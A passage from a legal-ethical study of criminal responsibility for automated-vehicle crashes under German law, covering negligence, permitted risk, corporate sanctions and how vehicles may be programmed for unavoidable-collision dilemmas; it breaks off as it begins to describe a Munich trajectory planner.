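- Foreseeability: such a person could have recognised that harm might follow. Someone who touches a wire without any reason to suspect that it triggers a bomb is not negligent.
- Avoidability: proper conduct would have prevented the harm. In 1957 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) dealt with a lorry driver who had overtaken a cyclist too closely. The cyclist was drunk and might have fallen under the wheels even if the lorry had kept its distance, so the driver was not criminally responsible for the death.
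- Attribution: the harm results from the risk that the accused created. If a careless driver injures someone who then dies because an arsonist sets fire to the hospital, German courts do not attribute the death to the driver.

The accused must also have been personally capable of doing better. A criminal court therefore has to consider a driver's naturally slow reactions, which a civil court ignores. Such a weakness alone seldom leads to an acquittal, because a driver who knows about it may be at fault for driving at all.

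### The driver at Level 2

Suppose a Level 2 car travelling at 80 km/h follows an old lane marking into roadworks and kills a worker while its driver reads a message. Breach of duty, foreseeability and attribution are clear, because the driver was responsible for catching such mistakes and the manual warns of them.

Avoidability is the difficult element. If the car was heading for the worker for the last 100 metres, an attentive driver would have had 4.5 seconds to react and could have stopped on a dry road within about 55 metres. But if the car swerved only 15 metres before the worker, the driver had 0.7 seconds, too little time for anyone to prevent the collision. The driver would then have to pay the fine for using a phone but would not be guilty of negligent homicide. Unlike a civil claimant, the prosecution has to rule out such a late swerve.

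Simpler systems raise the same problem. In the Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?*, Max Tauschhuber of the RobotRecht research centre in Würzburg discusses a parking assistant that injures a playing child because its sensors are dirty. He says the driver could still be criminally liable, even if they argue that the system parks by itself, because a driver who thinks ahead would anticipate dirty sensors and playing children.

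No German prosecution over a death caused by a Level 3 or Level 4 system appears to have been reported in 2025 or 2026, which is unsurprising given how few such vehicles there are. American prosecutors have brought charges, mainly against the person in the driver's seat. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* (Krisher and Dazio, 2022) reports one example. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US accident investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber, but prosecutors charged only the driver (Bo, *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*). American law would have allowed charges against Uber too, but the responsible prosecutor had found no basis for them. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

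### The Level 3 driver who misses a takeover request

A Level 3 driver may look away, so reading email is not a breach of duty until the system requests a takeover or something is obviously wrong. *Strafrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für autonomes Fahren* (2018) proposes going further in Switzerland, where the driver's duties of care would shrink as automation increases and disappear once the vehicle needs no driver.

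Suppose the driver ignores a takeover request and keeps typing. After ten seconds the car begins to brake, and it stops in its lane on the motorway. A motorcyclist hits it from behind and dies. The driver breached the duty to take over without delay, and anyone can foresee that a stationary car on a motorway is dangerous. An ordinary careful driver who had been reading would have taken over in about six seconds and kept the car moving. The motorcyclist may have been riding too fast, but in German law a victim's ordinary mistake usually reduces the sentence without excusing the accused.

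The result changes if the crash happens four seconds after the request. A careful driver might not have taken over by then either, so the court would have to acquit the accused of homicide, even if the accused never intended to respond. Such a case will often depend on the car's records, and the driver gets the benefit of any imprecision in the time stamps.

Why the driver missed the request also matters. A driver who fell asleep was probably negligent earlier, in driving on after noticing the tiredness, but one who collapsed from an unforeseeable illness is not at fault.

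### The technical supervisor

Eric Hilgendorf, who directs the Würzburg centre, finds it remarkable that the StVG reserves the technical supervisor's task for a natural person. In a chapter of Kischel and Rodi's *Driving without a Driver* (2023), he writes that one would sooner expect an AI system, since it can handle many requests at once and does not tire. The reasons he gives for choosing humans include that nobody has yet shown that AI can do the job almost without error, and that only people can be liable for damages. Prosecutors can also charge a human supervisor.

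Suppose the cyclist had died after the supervisor overlooked them and let the shuttle pass a broken-down van. If the cyclist was visible on the camera image for long enough, all four elements are probably present. The shuttle should have refused the dangerous manoeuvre, but the failure of that second safeguard does not excuse the supervisor. The supervisor and an engineer responsible for the safeguard could both be guilty, each for their own negligence.

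However, the supervisor may not be the person most to blame. If a manager assigned forty shuttles to one employee and demanded an answer within five seconds, a fatal mistake was bound to happen eventually, and the prosecution should examine how the manager organised the work. If the shuttle hits someone in ordinary driving without having contacted the control centre, the supervisor has normally breached no duty, because the law does not require supervisors to watch constantly.

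### The engineer and the manager

Gless and colleagues explain that German courts have largely applied manufacturers' civil duties, before and after the sale, in criminal law too. Universität Würzburg adds that the civil standard can be somewhat stricter, because companies can insure against damages but nobody can insure against a prison sentence. It also warns courts against judging with hindsight, because programming errors are almost inevitable and an accident always looks more predictable once it has happened.

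Compliance with technical standards does not settle whether someone was negligent. Münster (2022), in *Bestrafte Innovation?*, treats special safety rules only as an indication. Münster also examines whether the negligence offences are precise enough to meet the constitutional requirement that people can tell in advance what is punishable. The question is a serious concern for an engineer deciding whether another month of testing is necessary.

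In practice, the hardest step is identifying who is responsible. Suppose the robotaxi that mistook a mirrored wardrobe door for open road had killed one of the removal workers. One team selected the training images, another tested the software and a manager released it. A programmer whose code passed a proper review has probably done nothing punishable. But the manager could be punished for releasing the software to meet a deadline if a test report had described the problem with mirrors. A manager who recognised that people might die and accepted it could even be charged with intentional homicide.

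Gless and colleagues cite a 1990 BGH judgment on a leather spray as the leading case on criminal product liability. Users had suffered breathing difficulties, some of them life-threatening. The company's managing directors met in 1981 and decided to improve the warnings but not to recall the cans. The BGH held them criminally responsible for later injuries. Chemists had never identified the harmful substance, but it was enough that the courts could exclude other causes. No director could avoid responsibility by pointing to the votes of the others.

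Both points would help prosecutors in a case about driving software. Prosecutors would not have to explain exactly what happened inside a neural network if they could show that the software, and not the weather or the driver, caused the crash. They could also identify defendants if a board had discussed reports about mirrored doors and done nothing.

### The crash in Alzenau

Hilgendorf often uses a fatal accident from 2012, known as the Aschaffenburg case, to explain where criminal responsibility ends. A car with a lane-keeping assistant was approaching Alzenau, a town near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria, when its driver had a stroke and lost consciousness. The driver's hands still gripped the wheel and jerked it to the right. Without the assistant, the car would have run into the bushes and stopped, probably hurting no one. But the assistant steered it back onto the road, and it continued into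 the town at high speed and hit a young woman and her son, who both died at the scene.

The driver was not at fault, because nobody could have foreseen the stroke. Goethe-Institut and Universität Würzburg both describe the accident, but neither reports that the driver or anyone at the manufacturer was convicted.

The manufacturer's case is more complicated. Its engineers could have foreseen that a few drivers would lose consciousness and that the assistant would keep some of their cars on the road. Without the assistant, the mother and son would probably have lived. On these facts alone, one could argue that selling the assistant was negligent.

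### Why selling a dangerous product can be lawful

The same reasoning would make everyone who sells cars a criminal. In 2014, 3,377 people died on German roads, and every carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill someone. Under the German doctrine of permitted risk (erlaubtes Risiko), selling a product is not negligent if its benefits are so great that society tolerates the harm that remains despite proper care. Lane keeping is a good candidate for this exception, because drivers drift out of their lane through inattention much more often than they have a stroke.

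For self-driving cars, Gless and colleagues reach a similar result by rejecting two simpler answers. The first is that a manufacturer cannot be responsible for a learning machine because nobody can predict its actions. They reject this because the unpredictability is the reason for the duty of care, just as a zoo manager who releases a tiger cannot excuse himself by saying that tigers are wild animals. The second is that this unpredictability makes every accident legally foreseeable. Even the most careful manufacturer would then risk punishment for every death, and the cars would soon disappear from the market, together with their benefits.

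They would therefore limit the duty of care to using the best available knowledge and technology. They also consider saying that the manufacturer breaches a duty but has a justification. The legal result would be the same, but someone would have to tell the victim of an out-of-control car that the harm was justified.

Gless and colleagues also discuss whether a self-driving car could count as an ordinary risk of life, like a tree falling on a walker in the forest. In 2016 they thought such cars were too unusual to count as one, and the cars are still too unusual in Germany.

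Under the doctrine of permitted risk, a good safety record does not excuse every death. Suppose an automated fleet kills 20 people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed 40. The doctrine can cover deaths that a human driver would have prevented, as long as the manufacturer took proper care. But if three of the 20 died because of an error that the manufacturer knew about and could have corrected, the doctrine does not cover those three.

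To stay within the permitted risk, the people responsible at the manufacturer have to

- test the vehicles extensively, and observe closely how any self-learning functions develop,
- follow reports from customers and investigate even isolated malfunctions,
- correct the fault or warn people when a new danger emerges, and
- take the vehicles off the market if they can neither explain the malfunctions by misuse or outside interference nor correct them by reprogramming.

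Universität Würzburg describes the manufacturer's duties after the sale as a kind of return for the exemption from punishment. It leaves open whether these duties always include a free update, but a manufacturer must at least correct a known fault before delivering new vehicles. Public warnings about a security gap can help attackers find it.

These duties change how a repeat of the Aschaffenburg case should be judged. Manufacturers have known since 2012 that lane keeping can carry an unconscious driver into a town. A sensor that checks for hands on the wheel would not have helped, because the driver was still gripping it. A camera that monitors the driver's face might have helped if combined with an emergency stop system like the one Gasser and colleagues described in 2012. A manufacturer that could have fitted both the camera and the stop system at reasonable cost, but chose not to, would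 find it much harder to rely on permitted risk today.

### Deaths for which nobody answers

The main objection to this approach is that some victims' families will see no one held responsible. Universität Würzburg finds it understandable that people want a culprit when someone dies, and doubts that compensation deters companies that can pass the cost on to customers. Gless and colleagues worry that public support for the technology could collapse if neither the machine nor the people behind it can ever be guilty.

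The strength of the objection depends on what happened inside the company. Several people may have been careless in ways that nobody can trace to a particular defendant, or the software may have failed even though everyone worked properly. Most proposals help only if someone was careless.

Sanctioning the company is the obvious remedy when carelessness cannot be traced to an individual. Under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (OWiG), German authorities can fine a company only if one of its leading people has committed an offence connected with the business. Volkswagen paid €1 billion on this basis in 2018 over the diesel affair. Only €5 million was a penalty, the maximum for negligence at the time, and the rest was meant to remove the company's economic gain. A 2019 justice ministry plan would have allowed sanctions of up to 10 per cent of a large company's average annual turnover,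 but the Bundestag did not pass it before the 2021 election.

Switzerland goes further, allowing a court to fine a company up to five million francs if poor organisation makes it impossible to trace an offence to an individual. This rule would fit a manufacturer that kept no record of who had approved which software. *Mapping the Field* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) reports that Thomas Weigend has analysed whether to extend corporate criminal responsibility to harm caused by AI. The traditional German objection to punishing companies is that a company has no will of its own and cannot understand that it has done wrong. That may be a reason to call the sanction something other than punishment, but it is a weak reason for having no sanction, because a company can organise its testing well or badly and its owners will notice a large fine.

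Regulatory offences do not require the authorities to find someone who caused the death. The legislature can penalise a manager who releases software without the prescribed tests or conceals reports of malfunctions, whether or not anyone is hurt. The authorities could then act before anyone dies and, after a death, would not need to prove that the missing test would have prevented it. But the penalty would reflect the missing test and not the death, so the victim's family might regard it as an insult.

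If everyone involved took proper care, neither remedy applies, unless the legislature wants to punish people or companies for bad luck. Gless and colleagues would attribute such a death to society, which has chosen to accept the remaining risk in return for the benefits of the technology. They would set strict limits on that risk and tolerate less of it from a toy than from a car. This is the right answer for criminal law, which has always accepted that some accidents have no culprit. It is easier to accept because the victim's family can still claim compensation from the keeper's insurer.

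The victim's family may also want to know what happened, and without a trial it may never find out. After plane crashes, Germany's federal investigators publish the causes without assigning blame. A similar body for automated vehicles could give families an explanation even when there is nobody to convict.

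## What may a vehicle be programmed to do when it cannot avoid hurting someone?

An automated vehicle can kill someone even when its sensors, software and supervisor have all worked properly, because its developers may have decided in advance whom it should hit if it could no longer avoid a collision. The death is then the result they intended for that situation, and the law has to judge that intention.

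A vehicle is in a dilemma situation when it has at least two possible manoeuvres, each would cause a collision that injures someone, and the choice determines who is injured. There is no dilemma if hard braking would prevent the collision or if only one path is physically possible. Developers must decide how the software will respond to a dilemma, because it will do something when one arises, even if such situations are rare and unlike real driving, as critics object.

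### Three collisions

**Property against a person.** A driverless shuttle is travelling at 50 km/h when a child runs into the road 12 metres ahead. If the shuttle reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes hard, it still hits the child at about 30 km/h. It could instead steer into an empty parked car and cause €20,000 of damage. This is not a true dilemma, because only one option injures anyone. It becomes one if passengers are standing in the shuttle and hitting the car would throw them to the floor.

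**One stranger against several.** Three pedestrians step in front of a robotaxi, too close for it to stop. Braking in its lane would kill all three, and swerving would kill a cyclist who is riding correctly in the cycle lane. In a variant, the taxi is heading for four people crossing together and can steer just far enough to miss either the three on the left or the one on the right.

A car carrying one passenger rounds a bend on a mountain road, and a pedestrian is in its lane. The car can hit the pedestrian or drive over the edge.

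### The Ethics Commission's rules

The German government's main guidance on such cases comes from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). It had 14 members and a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio, in the chair. Most of the others were professors, in subjects from law and philosophy to software. The rest included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the head of the consumer federation, a former federal public prosecutor and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Eric Hilgendorf, the Würzburg criminal lawyer, chaired the working group on unavoidable harm. The members first met in September 2016 and published 20 rules in June 2017. Three of them concern dilemmas:

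- Rule 7 gives human life priority over other legally protected interests. The system must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 states that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is ethically beyond question.
- Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids setting victims off against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Finally, people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not.

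Rule 7 requires the shuttle to hit the parked car rather than the child. The Ethics Commission recognised that damage to property can injure people later, for example when a road tanker spills oil or a collision cuts off a whole region's electricity. It kept the rule anyway because developers could already implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. If no person is at risk, highly developed animals take priority over ordinary property, so the shuttle should scrape a parked car rather than run over a dog.

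Rule 8 is less helpful. It rests on the difference between judging a human driver after an accident and writing a rule before one. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find the driver not to blame after considering how little time there was and what the driver could see. The commission saw no way to turn this kind of judgment into code. A developer who accepts this still has to deliver software, and leaving out a special rule for dilemmas is also a choice. It may be a good one, but the car will then probably brake in its lane and hit whoever is there.

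### The two halves of rule 9

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself. Suppose a manufacturer programs 50,000 robotaxis to injure as few people as possible. This is general programming to reduce the number of injuries. But when one of the taxis meets the three pedestrians, the same programming makes it steer into the cyclist, which looks like setting one victim off against three.

The Ethics Commission tried to resolve this by pointing out that when developers write the code, nobody knows who will be injured. It argued that if the program reduces the risk to every road user equally, it was also in the interest of the people it later kills, as long as nobody could identify them in advance. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk of infection for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can name beforehand.

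The commission wrote that even in an emergency, nobody may sacrifice one person to save several others, and that every killing by an automated vehicle remains a wrong. It allowed for a possible exception where several lives are already under immediate threat and the only aim is to save as many as possible. Its members could not agree on every point of this question and recommended further study.

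That exception offers the best way to reconcile the two halves. A taxi already heading for four people may steer to hit one of them instead of the other three, but it may not turn towards a cyclist it was not going to hit. On this reading, the general programming may reduce the number of victims only among people already in danger. The commission did not adopt this reading as a rule, and its drawback is that three people die instead of one in the cyclist's case.

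The last part of rule 9, on people who are not involved, suggests that the car on the mountain road should spare the pedestrian, because a passenger who orders a robotaxi helps to create the risk and a pedestrian on the pavement does not. But the commission also wrote that the law cannot oblige vehicle users to sacrifice their own lives, and that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. In a similar case, with children on a hillside road, it worried that a programmer would be deciding about the death of a person who could otherwise have decided alone. If the car is programmed to go over the edge, somebody else has sacrificed the passenger, who as a driver could have made that choice.

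### What section 1e(2) turned into law

The German government (Bundesregierung, 2017) answered the report with an action plan subtitled "Ethik-Regeln für Fahrcomputer" (ethical rules for driving computers). Four years later, some of the rules became law for Level 4 vehicles. In *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, Kleemann and Arzt (2021) wrote that the transport ministry's first draft of the law paid too little attention to dilemmas. They welcomed the improved version but warned that the problem remains hard to solve legally, ethically and technically.

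Section 1e(2) no. 2 StVG requires the vehicle to have an accident avoidance system that

- is designed to avoid and reduce damage,
- takes account of the importance of the different legal interests when it cannot avoid harming one or another, with human life having the highest priority, and
- does not weigh people by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one life or another.

The German federal government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) explains why the provision is so general. The government preferred an abstract framework within which developers can set their parameters, because any list of individual dilemmas would have had gaps. It also wanted the provision to comply with the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life.

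The vehicle cannot pass the decision to the technical supervisor, because it has to handle sudden events in traffic without help.

The biggest gap in the provision is that it does not settle whether the number of victims matters. Being one of three is not a personal characteristic, so the ban on weighing people by such characteristics does not apply. A manufacturer could argue that the duty to reduce damage requires the taxi to hit the cyclist, since one death is less damage than three. A critic could answer that the legislature adopted the Ethics Commission's findings, including its ban on setting victims off against one another. The wording supports either argument. The provision also does not mention passengers or pedestrians, or explain how to compare a broken arm with a destroyed house. It covers only Level 4, and the technical requirements for Level 3 in section 1a contain nothing similar.

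Even the ban on using personal characteristics is hard to apply, because predictions of harm can depend on them. A car travelling at 30 km/h is more likely to kill an 80-year-old than a 20-year-old if it hits them. Software that estimates people's ages to predict harm, and then steers towards the smaller harm, will therefore tend to spare the old, even if nobody programmed it to prefer them. The safest reading is that a car may recognise a child to anticipate sudden movements and slow down early, but may not use the same information to choose whom to hit.

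EU law goes further on one point. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the type approval of Level 4 driving systems, protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting those inside it. A manufacturer therefore may not sell a car that always saves its passengers. The regulation does not require priority for people outside either, so a car may treat both groups alike. The system should also take the vulnerability of road users into account. This helps in the more usual version of the mountain road case, where the car must hit either the pedestrian or a wall. At 50 km/h the pedestrian may well not survive being hit, whereas a belted passenger will probably survive hitting the wall.

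| Case | Ethics Commission | Section 1e(2) StVG | EU regulation of 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child or empty parked car | Hit the car | Hit the car | Hit the car |
| Three pedestrians or a cyclist outside the danger | Do not sacrifice the cyclist | Open | Open |
| Three or one, all already in danger | Possibly hit the one, but no consensus | Open | Open |
| Passenger or pedestrian | No duty to sacrifice oneself, but no sacrifice of people not involved | Open | No priority for the passenger |

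The manufacturer decides much of what the "open" cells cover. It must declare to the KBA that its vehicle meets the requirements of section 1e(2). The Bundesregierung intended this declaration to be enough for a transitional period wherever the KBA could not yet test a technical requirement. The Ethics Commission had gone further, asking for public guidance on how to program the vehicles and an independent body to review that guidance. Section 1e does not require a manufacturer to publish what its cars will do.

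### The hijacked aircraft

German lawyers approach the case of the cyclist through a court decision on terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bundestag passed an Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone was about to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared that provision void.

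One reason was that the federation had no power to pass such a law. The other, which matters for cars, was that shooting down the plane violates the crew and passengers' right to life and their dignity. They are innocent and cannot escape, and the state treats them as objects when it kills them "as a means to save others". As Lepsius summarises the decision, deliberately causing the death of innocent people in this way violates a fundamental right.

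The government's supporters had offered several justifications, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected all of them:

- The passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that the constitution protects a life however long it will last, and that nobody on the ground could be sure of the prediction.
- Anyone who boards an aircraft accepts the risk of being shot down. The court called this a wholly unrealistic fiction.
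- The state has to protect the people on the ground. The court agreed, but held that the state may use only constitutional means to do so.

An aircraft carrying only the attackers would have been a different matter, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up.

At first sight, the decision rules out steering into the cyclist. The cyclist has an even stronger claim to protection than the airline passengers, because they were almost certain to die anyway, whereas the cyclist would have been unharmed if the taxi had stayed in its lane.

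The taxi case differs in two ways, however. The court dealt with soldiers who open fire on particular people, but software developers do not know whom their program will affect. The court also judged an act of the state, whereas a private company programs the taxi. This second difference matters little, since the KBA approves the vehicle under a statute that sets out how it must behave. A law that ordered taxis to kill the cyclist would raise the same constitutional question as the aviation law did. The main dispute is over whether the first difference matters. The Ethics Commission thought that it does. It noted that some constitutional lawyers and philosophers question the 2006 decision itself, but advised legislators to respect the decision.

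The court expressly left open how criminal law should judge someone who shoots down an aircraft without legal authority. That depends on the rules of necessity.

### What a human driver could plead

Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act is lawful if it is the only way to avert a present danger and the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. A driver who steers into a parked car to save a child easily meets this test. The parked car's owner has to put up with the damage but can claim compensation.

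A driver who swerves into the cyclist to save three pedestrians does not meet the test. In the prevailing German view, three lives do not outweigh one, because human lives cannot be weighed by number. The swerve is therefore unlawful, and the cyclist may defend against it. If it were lawful, the cyclist would have to accept being killed, because people must tolerate a lawful act of necessity.

Section 35 can still excuse a driver who commits an unlawful act to save their own life, or that of a relative or another person close to them. A parent who swerves into the cyclist because their own child is standing in the road may go unpunished. A driver who saves three strangers cannot use section 35, but many lawyers would excuse such a driver in an extreme case on grounds not written in the Code. They developed this excuse after 1945, when courts had to judge doctors who had put some patients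 on Nazi killing lists to keep others off them.

In 1951, the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel discussed a railway version of this dilemma, which the Ethics Commission cites as the legal form of the "trolley problem". A runaway goods wagon is rolling towards a full passenger train. A railwayman switches it to a siding, where it kills several workers. He has seconds to act and did not set the wagon in motion.

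A software developer is in neither position. Nobody is in danger while the developer writes the code, no relative is standing in the road, and there may be months to think it over. The developer therefore cannot rely on any excuse that depends on fear, closeness or the pressure of the moment. The program itself must be lawful, whereas a human driver can be excused for an unlawful act. The company has also put the taxi on the road, so it is more like someone who released the wagon than like the railwayman.

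The doctrine of conflicting duties is more promising. A lifeguard who sees two swimmers drowning and can reach only one acts lawfully whichever they save, because nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Similarly, a manufacturer has a duty towards each of the four people in the taxi's path not to run them over. It cannot fulfil all four duties, so it should be allowed to fulfil three. Strictly, the doctrine concerns duties to rescue, and lawyers disagree about extending it to duties not to harm. The extension seems right when everyone is already in the path of the same vehicle. It does not obviously cover the cyclist in the cycle lane, who was in no danger from the taxi until the software redirected it.

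### Before anyone knows who will be there

The main argument for minimising the number of victims takes up the point about timing. It has five steps:

1. Developers write the program long before any accident, when nobody knows who will be in front of the vehicle.
2. At that time, each of us could later be one of the three pedestrians or the single cyclist.
3. We are more likely to be one of the three, simply because there are more of them.
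4. A program that hits the smaller group therefore lowers everyone's risk of being killed.
5. A rule that lowers everyone's risk treats nobody as a mere means, so the law may permit it.

Suppose 100 such situations occur in a year in a country of 80 million people. In half of them, the three people are in the vehicle's lane and the single person is beside it. In the other half, the positions are reversed. If the vehicles always stay in their lane, 200 people die, which is a risk of 2.5 in a million for each inhabitant. If they always hit the smaller group, 100 people die and the risk falls to 1.25 in a million.

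German criminal lawyers have debated this reasoning since 2016, among them Armin Engländer in *Das selbstfahrende Kraftfahrzeug und die Bewältigung dilemmatischer Situationen* (2016), Thomas Weigend in *Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?* (2017), and Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers in *The Trolley Problem Reloaded* (2018). Each step after the second can be challenged.

The calculation wrongly assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in either group. A bicycle courier nearly always rides alone. Programming the vehicle to minimise victims instead of staying in its lane doubles the courier's risk, from being killed in half of these situations to being killed in all of them, and removes the risk to someone who always walks with two friends. No rule based on the number of victims can reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure", as the Ethics Commission required of the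 program.

The fair comparison is between two versions of the same car that differ only in what they do in a dilemma, and in that comparison the courier is worse off. Automated vehicles may prevent so many ordinary accidents that the courier is still safer overall, but that does not justify the program. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could defend a program that always hits the oldest person, as long as its cars were safe enough otherwise.

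Age is a further difficulty for the argument about risk. Everybody is young before they are old, so a program that spares the young would give each person a longer expected life at birth. If benefiting everyone in advance were enough to justify a rule, it would justify the distinction by age that rule 9 and section 1e prohibit. Defenders of minimisation can answer that a rule about age treats some people as worth less than others, while a rule about numbers counts each person as one. This is a good answer, but it relies on equality, so the argument about risk is not enough on its own.

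The most serious objection is that benefiting from a rule in advance does not cancel a person's rights when the rule is applied to them. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a lottery in which doctors kill a healthy person, chosen at random, and use the organs to save several patients. The lottery would lower everyone's risk of dying, but no legal system would allow it. Defenders of the rule reply that the doctors need the victim's body, whereas the taxi does not need the cyclist to save the three pedestrians, who would be just as safe if the cycle lane were empty.

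This distinction is important in moral philosophy but less useful in German constitutional law, because the soldiers did not need the airline passengers either. Shooting down an empty aircraft would have saved the people on the ground equally well, and the Federal Constitutional Court still found that the state would be treating the passengers as objects. The court also dismissed as a fiction the idea that airline passengers agree to be shot down. By the same reasoning, it is a fiction that cyclists agree to be run over for the benefit of others. The argument above relies on people's interests and not on their consent, but the court showed little sympathy for reasoning that uses a victim's presumed wishes to justify harming them.

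Hilgendorf takes a middle position. He argues that killing an innocent person is always wrong, but that killing one person is a lesser wrong than killing three. The law can therefore require developers to keep the number of victims low without declaring any of the deaths lawful. The Ethics Commission compared manufacturers' liability for collision avoidance systems to their liability for airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it has done everything reasonable to minimise such risks. Likewise, a manufacturer should face no special liability for a collision avoidance system that it has made as safe as it reasonably could.

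The comparison is not quite exact, because nobody wants an airbag to go off by mistake, whereas a taxi that swerves into the cyclist is doing what it was programmed to do. The doctrine of permitted risk normally covers harm that remains despite proper care, and it is hard to extend to harm that the developers selected. The comparison works much better if the program only chooses among people who are already in danger, since the developers are then limiting an accident rather than moving it to somebody else.

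The defensible program for a German manufacturer today is therefore one in which the vehicle brakes as hard as it can, accepts damage to property, and steers to hit fewer of the people already in its path. It ignores who those people are, does not turn towards people who were not in danger, and gives its passengers no priority. No German court has reviewed such a program.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

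In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) report six online surveys of public preferences, with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 per cent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

The participants were less keen on owning such a car. In another survey, they rated how likely they were to buy an automated car from 0 to 100. The median was 59 if the government did not regulate how the car decides and 21 if it required cars to minimise the number of deaths. The researchers called this a social dilemma, because people want others to drive cars that sacrifice their passengers but prefer to be protected in their own. They warned that a legal requirement to minimise deaths could slow the adoption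 of a technology that saves lives. The warning applies somewhat less to robotaxis, because the operator buys the vehicle and few people will ask about its programming before a short ride.

The best-known study is *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). They built an online game in which players chose which of two groups a car with failed brakes would kill, with 13 such choices per session. The groups differed in nine respects, including number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* by Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) notes that the dataset contains more than 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

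Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. These preferences varied in strength by region. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Middle Eastern countries. Many players also favoured people of high social status, such as executives, over the homeless.

The players were volunteers who had found a website, and young, educated men were overrepresented. The design also forced them to favour one side. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of treating both sides equally, and most of their participants then preferred that the car ignore features such as age, sex and status. Much of the players' apparent wish to discriminate may therefore result from the lack of that option.

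The preference for saving more people has held up better. Awad and colleagues (2020) put three classic trolley problems to 70,000 people in 42 countries. About 81 per cent approved of diverting a trolley from five people to one, but only 51 per cent approved of pushing someone in front of it to stop it, so approval also depended on how the one person would die.

Uncertainty also changes people's preferences. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) told participants that the outcomes of a manoeuvre were uncertain, as they would be on a real road. Many then preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, even when swerving was expected to cause less harm. This preference is closer to the modest program described above than to the Moral Machine's results.

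### Why a majority cannot decide it

The preference for sparing the young among Moral Machine respondents conflicts directly with section 1e(2), and a larger or better survey would not change that. Fundamental rights protect people against majorities, so an 80-year-old pedestrian would have the same rights even if 80 per cent of Germans wanted cars to spare the young. The Bundestag could not amend the constitution to allow cars to do so, because Article 79(3) of the Basic Law prohibits amendments that affect the guarantee of human dignity, however large the majority.

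The surveys also do not address the legal questions. A respondent who chooses on a screen to save three people has not considered whether the cyclist must tolerate the swerve, whether the state may approve the program, or who is responsible afterwards. When the same people approve of one kind of car but would rather buy another, a legislature cannot follow both preferences.

Public opinion has a proper role where the constitution leaves a choice. The Bundestag could decide, for instance, how much property damage a car should risk to save a dog, or whether manufacturers must publish their rules for dilemmas. It could also decide whether a vehicle already heading for four people must steer towards one person instead, or is only allowed to. The Ethics Commission asked for more study of that last question in 2017, and section 1e still does not settle it.

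## How should a vehicle share out risk in ordinary driving?

A robotaxi may never have to choose whom to hit, but it passes cyclists every day, and each time its software has to decide how much room to leave. An extra half metre is safer for the cyclist but brings the taxi closer to oncoming traffic. A single pass will almost certainly hurt nobody, but over millions of passes the distance affects how many cyclists and how many car occupants end up in hospital.

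### Speed, distance and lane position

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for automated driving. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the outcomes of real manoeuvres are uncertain, and driving means managing risk continuously rather than choosing once between two known outcomes. In the same year Patrick Lin pointed out that ordinary design decisions, such as how hard a car brakes, how much distance it keeps and how it passes cyclists, are moral choices about other people's risk.

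*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing where visibility is poor. Slowing down protects anyone about to step out but holds up traffic. A human driver makes this trade-off at each crossing, whereas a manufacturer has to build it into all its vehicles.

Dilemma cases are still useful because they remove uncertainty and show what a principle implies. Anyone who thinks that a car must never run down one person to save three should be able to explain why it may pass every cyclist 30 centimetres closer to make its occupants safer. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair devoted a book to such dilemmas. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) quotes their conclusion that "we the people have to decide who to save". The study of dilemmas also overlaps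 with the study of everyday risk, since a dilemma is a traffic situation in which someone is almost certain to be hurt.

### How the Munich planner chooses a path

In this debate, risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm. If severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury), a 10-in-a-million chance of harm of severity 0.5 is the same risk as a 5-in-a-million chance of harm of severity 1.

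A group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has turned this definition into software. According to the IEAI, the university's institute for AI ethics, the group's 2021 paper argued for studying all traffic situations, not only dilemmas. The software itself followed in Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which appeared in a journal in 2023. The planner works as follows:

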